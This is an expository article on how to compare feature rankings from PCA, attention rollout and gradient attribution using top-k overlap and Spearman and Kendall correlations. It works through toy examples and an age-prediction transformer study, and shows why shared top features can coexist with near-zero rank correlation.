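# Comparing feature rankings from PCA, attention rollout and gradient attribution: top-k overlap and rank correlation over all features

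## The two measures and the result that needs explaining

A feature ranking lists a predictive model's input variables in order of importance, by some stated standard. For example, if a model estimates a patient's age from seventy measurements taken in a medical examination, the ranking orders those measurements from most to least important. Researchers use such rankings to see which inputs a complex model relies on and to compare this with what experts already know.

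Feature-ranking methods measure importance in different ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most and scores each variable by how strongly it contributes to them. Attention rollout applies to transformers, neural networks whose layers pass information between the parts of an input through a mechanism called attention. It tracks how attention accumulates from the first layer to the last. Gradient attribution estimates each variable's contribution to the model's output from derivatives of the output with respect to the input. All three methods give every variable (or "feature") a single number, its feature score, and sorting the scores from largest to smallest produces the ranking.

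Each ranking contains n features. The k highest-ranked features are its head and the remaining n − k are its tail, so a ranking of 72 features with k = 6 has a head of six and a tail of 66. The number of features that two heads share is s.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said that they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. When results conflict, the analyst has to choose between them. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study by the same team, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

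The interviews also help explain why people compare ranks rather than scores. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because the numbers mean different things. One popular method returns the coefficients of a linear model, while another divides up a predicted probability. PCA, rollout and gradient attribution have the same problem, since their scores share no common unit. Converting scores to ranks removes the difference of scale but discards the distances between scores. Two features next to each other in a ranking are one rank apart whether their scores are nearly equal or very different.

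### Overlap and rank correlation

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common:

overlap = s / k

Top-k overlap runs from 0, when the two rankings have no top-k features in common, to 1, when they have the same top-k features in any order. Krishna and colleagues call this measure "feature agreement" and select the top features by the absolute value of their scores. It matches how their interviewees use explanations: 21 of the 25 described the set of top features as "the most critical piece of information", and they typically examined the top five to ten. Overlap ignores the order of features within the top k and the ranking of all features below it.

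The Jaccard index is a similar measure that divides s, the number of shared features, by the number of distinct features in the two top-k lists combined, which is 2k − s. It is lower than the overlap except when the lists share no features or all of them. For example, two lists of six features that share four have an overlap of 0.67 and a Jaccard index of 0.50. Readers therefore have to check which denominator a reported "top-k agreement" uses.

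Spearman's correlation, written ρ, covers all n features. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks in place of scores. When neither ranking contains ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n)

where d is the difference between a feature's rank in one list and its rank in the other, and the sum runs over every feature. The denominator becomes less mysterious once one knows that (n³ − n)/6 is the average value of Σd² for two rankings in random order. Spearman's ρ is thus 1 minus the ratio of the actual squared differences to the squared differences that chance would produce on average. Identical rankings give 1, an exact reversal gives −1, and a value near 0 means that a feature's rank in one list is no linear guide to its rank in the other. Position in the list has no special weight: exchanging the features at ranks 1 and 2 adds as much to Σd² as exchanging those at ranks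 71 and 72.

Kendall's correlation, τ, is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Krishna and colleagues use the first share alone and call it "pairwise rank agreement". If that share is p and there are no ties, then τ = 2p − 1. A variant called τ_b corrects for ties.

Five features are enough to work all three measures by hand.

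| Feature | Rank by method 1 | Rank by method 2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and n³ − n is 125 − 5 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five features make ten pairs. The two methods order A and B differently, and also D and E, but they agree on the other eight pairs, so τ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With k = 2, both heads consist of A and B, so the overlap is 1.

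The overlap changes with k. At k = 1 the top features are A in one list and B in the other, so the overlap is 0. At k = 4 the lists share A, B and C among their top four, so it is 0.75. An overlap of 1 also does not imply the same order, since A and B each change position between the lists. Some analysts would count that as a disagreement, since 18 of the 25 interviewees said that they also pay close attention to the order of the top features.

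Because the measures respond to different parts of a ranking, some researchers report both. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method that allows for dependence between features, defines two separate disagreement diagnostics, one from τ_b over the complete ranking and the other from the Jaccard index of the top-k sets. The choice of measure can affect which method scores best. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) presents a gradient-based method and a benchmark of artificial datasets with known true feature scores. The new method has the highest mean Spearman correlation with the true scores on every dataset, yet on a linear task an older method, LIME, recovers more of the true top k. On another task SHAP, an attribution method derived from game theory, also leads on the top k, but by only 0.001, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

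Real data show a similar split between coarse and fine agreement. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among its features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe that two methods frequently agree only on coarse features and differ, sometimes sharply, on relative order. Krishna and colleagues applied six such methods to a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. Overlap among the top five features tended to be somewhat higher than rank correlation, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods the Spearman correlation was negative on multiple defendants. The overlap figures somewhat overstate agreement, because any two sets of five drawn from seven features share at least three, so overlap cannot fall below 0.6. A dataset with many more than k features shows the contrast more clearly.

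### The age-prediction study

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua reported such a case in July 2026 in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*. They trained transformers to predict a person's age from metabolomic data, which record the small molecules that metabolism produces, and clinical variables such as albumin and LDL cholesterol. The paper is mainly a mathematical study of what happens to the rollout matrix as a transformer gets deeper. A smaller part compares feature rankings and contains the result discussed here.

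The data came from an existing biomedical cohort in which each participant contributed one observation. After excluding incomplete records, the researchers had 12,744 samples for training, 1,593 for validation and 1,594 for testing. They started with 75 variables and removed one from each pair with an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 in the training data, which left 72. This removed near-duplicates, but the remaining variables could still be substantially correlated.

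Every model treated each variable as a separate token, and attention passes information between tokens. The architectures differed mainly in depth. Biccari and colleagues trained models at nine depths, from 3 to 20 attention layers, using three random seeds at each depth. The seed determines a model's random starting weights, among other things. Predictive accuracy hardly changed with depth. R², the share of the variation in age that the predictions account for, stayed at about 0.68 to 0.70, and the mean absolute error stayed close to six years. Any differences in the rankings between depths therefore did not come with large differences in accuracy.

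For each pair of methods, the researchers computed the overlap of the top six features and Spearman's ρ over all 72, then averaged both over the three seeds. Rollout and gradient attribution shared between two and five of their top six features in individual runs. Their mean overlap ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 across depths, or from three to about 4.7 of the six features. Gradient attribution and PCA shared about two of six on average, and rollout and PCA shared few.

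These contrasts disappeared over the complete rankings, where Spearman's correlation was close to zero for all three pairs of methods at every depth. Biccari and colleagues show the individual correlations only in a figure and do not quantify "close to zero" in the text, so the result cannot support fine distinctions between pairs. The cohort's data are not public, although researchers can apply for access, so an outsider cannot simply rerun the analysis to obtain the values.

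Attention rollout and gradient attribution had the highest top-k overlap of any pair of methods, yet their rank correlation was much like that of the pairs that agreed poorly. This is odder than a plain disagreement. If the two methods measured unrelated things, they should also share few top features, and if they measured nearly the same thing, their correlation should be clearly positive. An analyst who saw only the overlap could report that the two methods broadly agree about which variables matter in predicting age, while one who saw only the correlation could report, from the same trained models, that they have almost nothing in common.

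For one 11-layer model, the paper lists the top six variables by each method. The three lists contain eleven different variables, including albumin, LDL cholesterol, glucose, urea and triglycerides. The PCA list differs substantially from the other two. Biccari and colleagues find this unsurprising, since PCA uses only the variation in the input data, not the prediction task. They also point out that the PCA scores are nearly uniform. Small differences in score must therefore decide which variables make the PCA top six, which is a reason not to give much weight to exactly which ones appear there.

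They explain the larger puzzle by saying that rollout and gradient attribution share some highly ranked variables but order many of the middle- and low-ranked ones very differently. This shows where the rankings disagree, but not why. Each method might order these variables consistently but differently from the other, or one or both might order them almost arbitrarily. A single correlation near zero is compatible with either explanation. The second is plausible because the rankings varied between training runs.

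A second dataset in the same paper gave a different result. It consists of synthetic records that the researchers generated with ChatGPT, asking for plausible ranges and relationships among common metabolic, biochemical and clinical variables. It has 24,000 training samples and, after the same filtering, 18 features. The models reached an R² of about 0.90. The Spearman correlations between rollout and gradient attribution were moderately positive at several depths, while correlations involving PCA were again weak. Comparing rollout with gradient attribution therefore does not always give a near-zero correlation. But the two datasets differ in their number of features, their origin and how predictable age is, so we cannot tell which of these made the difference. Biccari and colleagues offer the second dataset only as an illustration. Its records have no specified statistical process behind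 them, and there are no known true feature effects against which to check the rankings.

Biccari and colleagues also call the main result descriptive and exploratory. It rests on one cohort and three training runs per depth, and the paper is a preprint that they have submitted to a journal but not yet published there. Rollout follows attention and leaves out other parts of a transformer's computation, including the normalisation steps and the small feed-forward networks inside each layer. For that reason, they do not treat a high rollout score as evidence that a variable causes the prediction, or even that the model depends on it. They say that only experiments which intervene on individual variables could establish such relevance. The gradient scores require a reference sample for comparison. The researchers drew 256 records from the test set after training had finished, so the choice could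 not have influenced the models. The overlap figures all refer to the top six variables, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is sensitive to that threshold.

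## Producing the three rankings

The three feature scores that Biccari and colleagues compare all involve choices that are easy to overlook and that can reorder the features.

### The PCA score

PCA starts from a table with one row per person and one column per feature. Biccari and colleagues first standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts features such as albumin and glucose on the same scale. PCA then replaces the n features with n uncorrelated variables called principal components, each a weighted sum of the features. The first component has the largest variance of any such sum whose squared weights add up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance among those sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier components.

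The weight of feature j in component c is its loading, ζ_cj. The singular value ω_c gives the size of the component: ω_c² is the component's variance multiplied by N, the number of people. The study's PCA score for feature j is

r_j = Σ_c ω_c |ζ_cj|

where the sum runs over all n components. The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

Biccari and colleagues describe r_j as a feature's overall contribution to the principal-component representation of the data. This might suggest that features with more variance score higher, but on standardised data they cannot. The components together reproduce the data exactly, so the squared values of feature j add up to Σ_c ω_c² ζ_cj². A standardised feature has a variance of 1, which makes this sum equal to N for every feature. (The equality is only approximate if the PCA uses different records from those that supplied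 the means and standard deviations.)

Each feature therefore has n numbers, ω_c ζ_cj, whose squares always add up to N. The score is the sum of their absolute values. It is smallest, at √N, when a single component accounts for all of the feature's variance, and largest, at √(nN), when every component accounts for an equal share. The score thus ranks features by how widely their variance is spread over the components, not by how much variance they have.

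Three standardised variables are enough to show this. Let A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and let C be uncorrelated with both. The components are then the sum of A and B, C by itself, and the difference between A and B, with variances of 1.8, 1 and 0.2. A has a loading of 1/√2 on the sum and on the difference, so its score in units of √N is

(√1.8 + √0.2) / √2 = 1.26

B has the same score. C lies entirely on one component and scores 1. The squares add up to 1 for both A (0.9 + 0.1) and C (1).

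Other ways of turning a PCA into feature scores give different rankings. One is the absolute loading on the first component, which measures how strongly a feature contributes to the dominant pattern of variation. Another is the share of a feature's variance that the first q components explain, (1/N) Σ_{c=1}^{q} ω_c² ζ_cj².

| Feature | Study's score (units of √N) | First-component loading | Variance explained, q = 1 | Variance explained, q = 2 |
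|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Features A and B rank first with one component, and C ranks first with two. With all three components, every feature has 100% of its variance explained, so no ranking is possible. Readers can't tell which of these rankings "PCA importance" refers to unless the analyst gives the formula.

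The study's score also does not measure how strongly a feature correlates with others. If the correlation between A and B rises from 0.8 to 0.99, their scores fall to 1.07, because nearly all of their variance moves onto one component. If the correlation drops to 0.1, their scores rise to 1.41, well above the score of C, even though A and B are then almost uncorrelated and C is uncorrelated with any other feature. Sample correlations are rarely exactly zero, so small accidental correlations can change how the components mix weakly related features, which changes those features' scores.

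The fixed sum of squares helps explain why the PCA scores in the age study are nearly uniform. Standardising removes the differences in variance that would otherwise separate the features, leaving only differences in spread. These could be large, since with 72 features the highest possible score is √72 (about 8.5) times the lowest, but they are evidently small among the top-ranked variables in this dataset.

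### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced rollout for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to correct a problem with reading attention weights directly. In the first layer, an attention weight connects two input words. By the sixth layer, each position holds a vector that mixes information from many words, so a weight on that position no longer corresponds to one word. In their example, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Rollout traces the weights back through the earlier layers to the input.

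In the age-prediction models, each position is a feature. A layer's attention matrix A has a row for each feature that receives information and a column for each feature that supplies it. Entry A_ij is the weight that feature i gives to feature j, and each row adds up to 1. In this study, each layer has four attention heads, which compute separate attention matrices in parallel. Rollout starts by averaging these four matrices.

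The second step allows for the residual connection, through which a layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Abnar and Zuidema write the updated vectors as V + AV, or (I + A)V, where I is the identity matrix. Rescaling so that the rows again add up to 1 gives

P = ½(I + A)

The third step multiplies these matrices over all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = P_L · … · P_2 · P_1

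Entry R_ij estimates, from attention alone, the share of feature i's final position that comes from feature j. Biccari and colleagues compute R for each person, average the matrices over the dataset and sum each column to get that feature's rollout score.

For example, suppose a single layer with three features has an averaged attention matrix with rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Averaging this matrix with the identity gives the following.

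| Receiving feature | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Column sum | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The ranking is 1, 2, 3. The column sums always add up to n, so their average is 1.

With more layers, information can travel by several routes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out one rollout entry as a sum over paths, and adding a second layer identical to the first allows the same calculation here. Information from feature 2 can reach feature 1 directly, in either the first layer (0.80 × 0.10) or the second (0.10 × 0.65), or through feature 3 (0.10 × 0.15). These products add up to 0.16, the same entry that matrix multiplication gives. The column sums become 1.40, 0.84 and 0.77.

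#### Why the study sums columns

Abnar and Zuidema's model passed a special token's final vector to the classifier, so they could read off that token's row instead of summing columns. The age-prediction models have no such token, so each feature's score has to combine all n rows.

Biccari and colleagues justify the column sum with a theorem about matrices whose rows are nearly alike. They measure the difference between rows with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between entries in the two rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no overlap. In the example it is 0.60 after one layer and 0.36 after two. If the same layer were repeated many times, every row would approach (0.53, 0.25, 0.22).

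A matrix with identical rows has rank one, and any one of its rows describes it completely. By the theorem, each row of R differs from the average row by at most 2(n − 1)/n times the Dobrushin coefficient, again in total absolute difference. The average row is the column sums divided by n, so the column sums describe R almost completely when the coefficient is small. In the trained models, the coefficient fell from 0.17 at three layers to 0.00076 at eleven and 0.0000015 at twenty.

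Much of this decline comes from how rollout is constructed. If every attention matrix had identical rows, averaging each with the identity would give a coefficient of exactly 2^−L, or 0.125, 0.00049 and 0.00000095 at these depths. The measured values are within a factor of two of this at all nine depths. A small coefficient is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything, and Biccari and colleagues caution that they did not measure how much training contributes to it.

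A simpler argument for column sums works at any depth. The models average the final vectors of all features before making a prediction. Under the rollout approximation, feature j's weight in that average is its column sum divided by n, whether or not the rows are alike.

The theorem allows the column sums to be nearly or exactly equal. If every entry of the matrix is 1/n, for example, the rows are identical and every feature gets the same score. The study reports how far the average row is from uniform, which equals the mean absolute deviation of the column sums from 1. This distance was between 0.13 and 0.16 for trained models and 0.018 for untrained models with random weights. The trained models had more uneven scores, but a typical feature's rollout score was still only about 15% away from the average, so small changes in attention could reorder many features.

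#### What rollout leaves out

An attention weight determines how much of one feature's vector passes to another, but not what that vector contains. The model multiplies the vectors by a learned matrix, the value projection, before combining them, and then multiplies the result by an output projection. Either projection can shrink a heavily attended feature's contribution to almost nothing. Rollout ignores both, along with normalisation and the feed-forward networks. Its entries also cannot be negative, so it cannot represent two contributions that cancel. The weight of ½ treats a layer's input and its attention output as equally important, although their sizes may be quite different in a trained model.

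Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged making many simplifying assumptions, and their comparisons of rollout with gradients gave mixed results. On a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, final-layer rollout had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.54 with input gradients, compared with 0.46 for raw attention. On a larger pretrained model that classifies sentence sentiment, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.09, so it was already clear in 2020 that rollout could rank inputs very differently from gradients. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which proposes a method that adds gradient information to attention, notes that Abnar and Zuidema had not tested rollout on benchmarks whose relevance labels are independent of the model.

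### Gradient attribution

The derivative of a model's output with respect to one input measures how fast the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. The simplest gradient score for a person with feature values x is the derivative itself:

∂f/∂x_j (x)

It measures sensitivity. A feature can have a steep slope and still contribute little to a particular prediction, because the person's value is close to average. Gradient times input takes the value into account:

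x_j · ∂f/∂x_j (x)

Multiplying a feature's gradient by its value gives exactly that feature's term in the sum when the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, the gradient can vary with the input, so the products may not add up to anything meaningful.

Integrated gradients solves this by choosing a reference input, the baseline x′, and averaging the slope along the straight line from x′ to x:

(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

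The scores of all features then add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two predictions. The result depends on the baseline, however, and for medical measurements there is no obvious equivalent of a blank image. Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a background sample of real records and averages over it:

E[(x_j − x′_j) · ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here x′ is a random record from the background and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the person and its average prediction for the background.

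Biccari and colleagues use GradientExplainer, a tool in the SHAP package that estimates this average by sampling. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for GradientSHAP, a version in another package. Each trial adds a little noise to the input, draws a baseline, picks a random point on the line between the two and computes the gradient there. The gradient is then multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, and the score is the average of these products over many trials.

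The four methods can disagree even on a model with two features. One such model, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂², predicts 7 for a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (−1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Expected gradients, both baselines | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 |

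Feature 2 ranks first in the top three rows and feature 1 in the other two, although the model and the person are the same throughout. The plain gradients add up to 7 by coincidence. The integrated-gradients sums match the differences between the person's prediction and the baseline predictions, since f is 0 at the first baseline and −2 at the second.

The background sample therefore determines what expected gradients scores explain. With a background of people in their twenties, the scores would explain why a model predicts a greater age for someone than for a typical twenty-year-old. Biccari and colleagues used 256 random test records, so their scores explain departures from the average prediction in the cohort. They argue that drawing the background from the training data would have made a negligible difference. To support this, they trained a classifier to tell training records from test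 records, and it did no better than guessing, with an AUC (area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.495. This is good evidence that the two sets have similar distributions, but it does not show how much the ranking would change with another random draw of 256 records.

### Why rollout and Shapley values need not give the same ranking

SHAP is named after the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. To explain a prediction, one reveals a person's feature values one at a time, filling in the rest from reference data, and records how much the expected prediction changes when feature j is revealed. The Shapley value of feature j is the average of this change over all orders of revealing the features. GradientExplainer approximates these values.

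Biccari and colleagues prove a result that connects rollout to exact Shapley values in a much simplified model. They suppose that the rollout matrix R is the same for everyone and that the prediction is a weighted sum of the mixed features, Σ_i β_i Σ_j R_ij x_j, plus an error of at most ε in absolute value. They also assume that the features are independent and have a mean of zero. A feature's importance, defined as its mean absolute Shapley value, then satisfies

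importance of j ≤ β⁺ × (column sum of j) × E|x_j| + 2ε

where β⁺ is the largest absolute weight. A feature with a low rollout score therefore cannot have a very high importance in this setting. But the bound is only a ceiling, and a feature with a high rollout score can have any importance below it, including zero.

The three-feature example shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, ε is 0, and the prediction uses only the third mixed feature, so β = (0, 0, 1). The ceilings are the column sums, 1.25, 0.90 and 0.85. The actual importances are the entries in the third row of the matrix, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65. Feature 3 is therefore last in the rollout ranking but first in the Shapley ranking. The two rankings would match if all the weights in β were equal, but the theorem doesn't require equal weights.

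The rollout and gradient rankings may also differ because of how the age-prediction models read their inputs. The models convert each value x_j into a vector by multiplying it by a learned vector w_j and adding a constant vector. Suppose that the later layers only mixed these vectors with fixed weights, as rollout describes. The coefficient of x_j in the prediction would then be its rollout weight multiplied by the product of w_j and the final output layer's weights. A gradient includes this product, which rollout omits. Rollout scores differ from their average by only about 15%, so moderate variation in the product across features would be enough to largely determine the gradient ranking. Biccari and colleagues do not report these products, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

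They also do not claim that their bound explains the agreement they observed. Independence is a strong assumption for medical measurements, and they point out that standardising or decorrelating the data does not necessarily produce it.

### Choices that change a ranking before any comparison

Gradient scores can be positive or negative, so an analyst has to decide how to handle the sign. If a feature adds two years to one person's predicted age, subtracts two from another's and leaves a third unchanged, its signed average is 0 but its average absolute value is 1.33. With expected gradients, every feature's signed scores average to zero, whatever the model, if the people under study and the background sample have the same distribution. This is because swapping the person and the baseline reverses the sign of x_j − x′_j but leaves the line between them unchanged, so the two contributions cancel.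 A ranking by signed averages would then mostly reflect sampling error.

The usual solution is to take the absolute value of each person's scores before averaging. This also makes the scores more comparable with those from rollout and PCA, which are never negative. Biccari and colleagues define importance this way in their theorem, but they do not specify in the paper how they combined different people's GradientExplainer scores. Readers can check this in their public code.

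The scale of the features also affects some of the rankings. For example, laboratories report glucose in either mg/dL or mmol/L, and one mmol/L is 18 mg/dL. The plain gradient per mmol/L is therefore 18 times the gradient per mg/dL, which could easily move glucose from the bottom of a ranking to the top. Gradient times input does not change, because the value shrinks by the same factor, and integrated and expected gradients do not change either if the baselines are also converted. The PCA score does change if the data are not standardised. If C in the earlier example were recorded in a unit that doubled its values, its score would rise from 1 to 2 and it would overtake A and B. Standardising removes this dependence on units but has the drawback of the fixed sum of squares.

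Rollout and gradient attribution both score the features separately for each person, so producing a single ranking for the dataset requires combining the scores across people. One can average the scores and rank the averages, or rank the features for each person and average the ranks. Suppose that three people have scores of 6, 1 and 1 for feature A and 2, 2 and 2 for feature B. A has the higher average score, 2.67 against 2, but B has the better average rank because it scores higher than A for two of the three people. Averaging scores gives more influence to people with large scores, while averaging ranks gives everyone the same influence but ignores how large the differences between scores are.

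Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders on image classifiers in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They wanted to detect shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. Their method, OSCAR, divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by attribution and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then correlates these median ranks between models. One advantage of ranking first is that any strictly increasing transformation of a model's scores leaves the result unchanged. Such a transformation can change the result if the scores are averaged first. For instance, taking logarithms of the scores in the example above would put B ahead of A.

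Achara and colleagues found that averaging before ranking was less informative than ranking first, though they call the order of these steps a design choice. They based this finding on how the correlations between models changed as they weakened the shortcut in the training data, not on comparison with a known true ranking. They also avoid ranking the median ranks a second time, which Spearman's correlation would do. A second ranking could treat the small gap between regions with median ranks of 39.5 and 40.5 like a much larger one.

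The age study averages over people before ranking the features, at least for rollout. Averaging the matrices over people and then summing the columns gives the same scores as averaging each person's column sums. With PCA, there is no choice of order, because it produces a single score per feature from the whole table and no scores for individual people.

Combining scores can also hide disagreement. Kraft and colleagues built a tool that helps sleep specialists find arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings with many channels, such as breathing, pulse and muscle activity. They compared GradientSHAP with DeepLIFT, a method that scores inputs by how far they move a network's internal activations from a reference state. When they ranked channels by the sum of their positive scores over time, the two methods' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. When they instead compared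 the scores from moment to moment within each channel for one randomly selected arousal, most correlations were weak and only one was moderate. DeepLIFT ranked pulse second in importance over the whole dataset, but pulse had the lowest moment-to-moment agreement. The first comparison ranks channels while the second ranks points in time, and a single arousal may be unrepresentative. Still, a high correlation between dataset-level rankings does not guarantee that two methods explain an individual prediction in the same way.

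## Why shared top features can leave Spearman's correlation near zero

Biccari and colleagues found that rollout and gradient attribution shared many top features but had a rank correlation near zero. This result follows mostly from how Spearman's ρ is calculated. The top six are only a twelfth of the 72 features, and ρ depends mainly on how the two methods order the other 66.

### Splitting ρ into head and tail

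Suppose first that two rankings have the same top k features (the head), possibly in different orders. The remaining m = n − k features (the tail) are then also the same in both rankings, and Σd² splits into a head part and a tail part. Let ρ_head and ρ_tail be Spearman's correlations within the head and the tail, with the tail renumbered from 1 to m. Renumbering subtracts k from both ranks of each tail feature, so d doesn't change.

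Solving the definition of ρ for the squared differences gives (1 − ρ_head)(k³ − k)/6 for the head and (1 − ρ_tail)(m³ − m)/6 for the tail. Substituting both into the formula for the whole list gives

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ_head)(k³ − k)/(n³ − n) − (1 − ρ_tail)(m³ − m)/(n³ − n)

Since n = k + m, the difference n³ − k³ − m³ equals 3kmn, and the expression becomes

ρ = 3k(n − k)/(n² − 1) + ρ_head (k³ − k)/(n³ − n) + ρ_tail (m³ − m)/(n³ − n)

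The first term is what agreement on which features belong in the head contributes to the correlation. It does not depend on how features are ordered within the head or within the rest.

We can check this with the earlier five-feature example. Both methods had A and B in their top two, but in opposite orders, so ρ_head is −1. One method ranked the remaining features C, D, E and the other ranked them C, E, D, so ρ_tail is 0.5. The three terms, 0.75, −0.05 and 0.10, add up to 0.8, the value found before.

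For 72 features and a head of six, the formula is

ρ = 0.229 + 0.0006 ρ_head + 0.770 ρ_tail

The three weights add up to 1. Two methods that rank the top six features identically but order the other 66 in unrelated ways therefore have an expected ρ of only 0.23. The order within the top six hardly affects ρ. Reversing it lowers ρ by 0.001, while swapping the features at ranks 20 and 30 lowers it by 0.003. An analyst can therefore learn almost nothing from ρ about which feature comes first.

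Kokol Bukovšek, Lazić and colleagues (2026), in *The exact region determined by Spearman's footrule, Gini's gamma and Kendall's tau*, prove a version of this formula for continuous variables, which is also the limit for very long rankings. They allow any number of blocks, where a block is a set of features that occupies the same stretch of ranks in both lists. If block b takes up a share l_b of the list and has an internal correlation of ρ_b, then

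ρ = 1 − Σ l_b³ (1 − ρ_b)

A small head counts for so little because the weight of a block's internal order is the cube of the block's share of the features. A head with a twelfth of the features has a weight of 1/1,728, compared with 1,331/1,728 for the tail. Kokol Bukovšek and colleagues also point out that a block's position doesn't affect its weight. Two methods that agree only on the six least important of 72 features therefore have the same expected ρ as two methods that agree only on the six most important.

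Coarse agreement over the whole list raises ρ. If two methods put the same 36 features in the upper half but order both halves at random, the expected ρ is 0.75. If they share a top six, a middle 30 and a bottom 36, again with random order inside each group, it is 0.80. A ρ near zero in the age study therefore means that rollout and gradient attribution did not agree even on this rough division, unless they ordered features in opposite ways within the groups.

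Kendall's τ has the same weakness in a milder form. In the formula for continuous variables, the shares enter as squares instead of cubes. For a finite list one can simply count pairs. Of the 2,556 pairs among 72 features, 15 lie within the top six, 2,145 lie within the tail and 396 consist of one feature from each. Two rankings with the same head agree on all 396 mixed pairs, so

τ = 0.155 + 0.006 τ_head + 0.839 τ_tail

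The order of the top-ranked features counts about ten times as much as in ρ, but still makes up less than 1% of the total.

### Heads that share only some features

The heads in the age study were not identical, so the calculation has to allow for s shared features out of k. Suppose each method orders the features within its head at random, and does the same within its tail. A feature in a method's head then has an average rank of (k + 1)/2, and a feature in its tail has an average rank n/2 places lower. With n = 72 and k = 6, these averages are 3.5 and 39.5.

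Any expected correlation can come only from these averages. The share of features in both heads is s/n, and if membership of the two heads were unrelated it would be k²/n². The expected covariance of the ranks is therefore (n/2)² (s/n − k²/n²), or (ns − k²)/4. The variance of the ranks 1 to n is (n² − 1)/12. Dividing the first by the second gives

expected ρ = 3(ns − k²)/(n² − 1)

When s = k, this is the first term of the decomposition. The term is zero when s = k²/n, the average number of features shared by two random top-k sets, which is 0.5 here. Each further shared feature adds 0.042 to the term.

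The ρ for an individual pair of rankings can be well above or below its expected value. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of ρ under the same assumption of random order.

| Shared features (s) | Top-six overlap | Expected ρ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
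| 5 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

When two rankings share three of their top six features, ρ would be negative by chance in roughly one pair in six. Even when they share all six, the expected ρ is only a little more than two standard deviations above zero.

*Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) gives the variance of Spearman's ρ for independent rankings as 1/(n − 1) and that of Kendall's τ as 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). For 72 features, the standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.08. Agreement on the entire top six, with the other 66 features ranked at random, raises either measure by about 1.9 times its standard deviation, so switching from ρ to τ does not make the shared top features any easier to detect.

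These standard deviations assume that every ordering of the features is equally likely. The random walks in that paper violate the corresponding assumption because each value depends on the one before, so two unrelated walks can have a large rank correlation. Medical variables violate it because they are often correlated with each other. If three variables are strongly correlated, a method may well give them similar scores, so they move up or down the ranking together. In the extreme case, if the 72 features formed 24 groups of three and both methods always ranked the members of a group next to each other, the standard deviation of ρ for two unrelated rankings would be about 0.21. Removing near-duplicate variables, as Biccari and colleagues did, limits this problem but does not eliminate it, so the figure of 0.12 is probably too small for their data.

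### The age study's two findings are compatible

The expected ρ is linear in s, so the formula also works for averages over several runs. If the order of the features were otherwise random, the mean overlaps of 0.50 to 0.78 between rollout and gradient attribution would give an expected ρ between 0.10 and 0.17. In individual runs, where the two methods shared two to five features, the expected ρ would be between 0.06 and 0.19. Such values are hard to tell from zero with three runs per depth and a standard deviation of at least 0.10.

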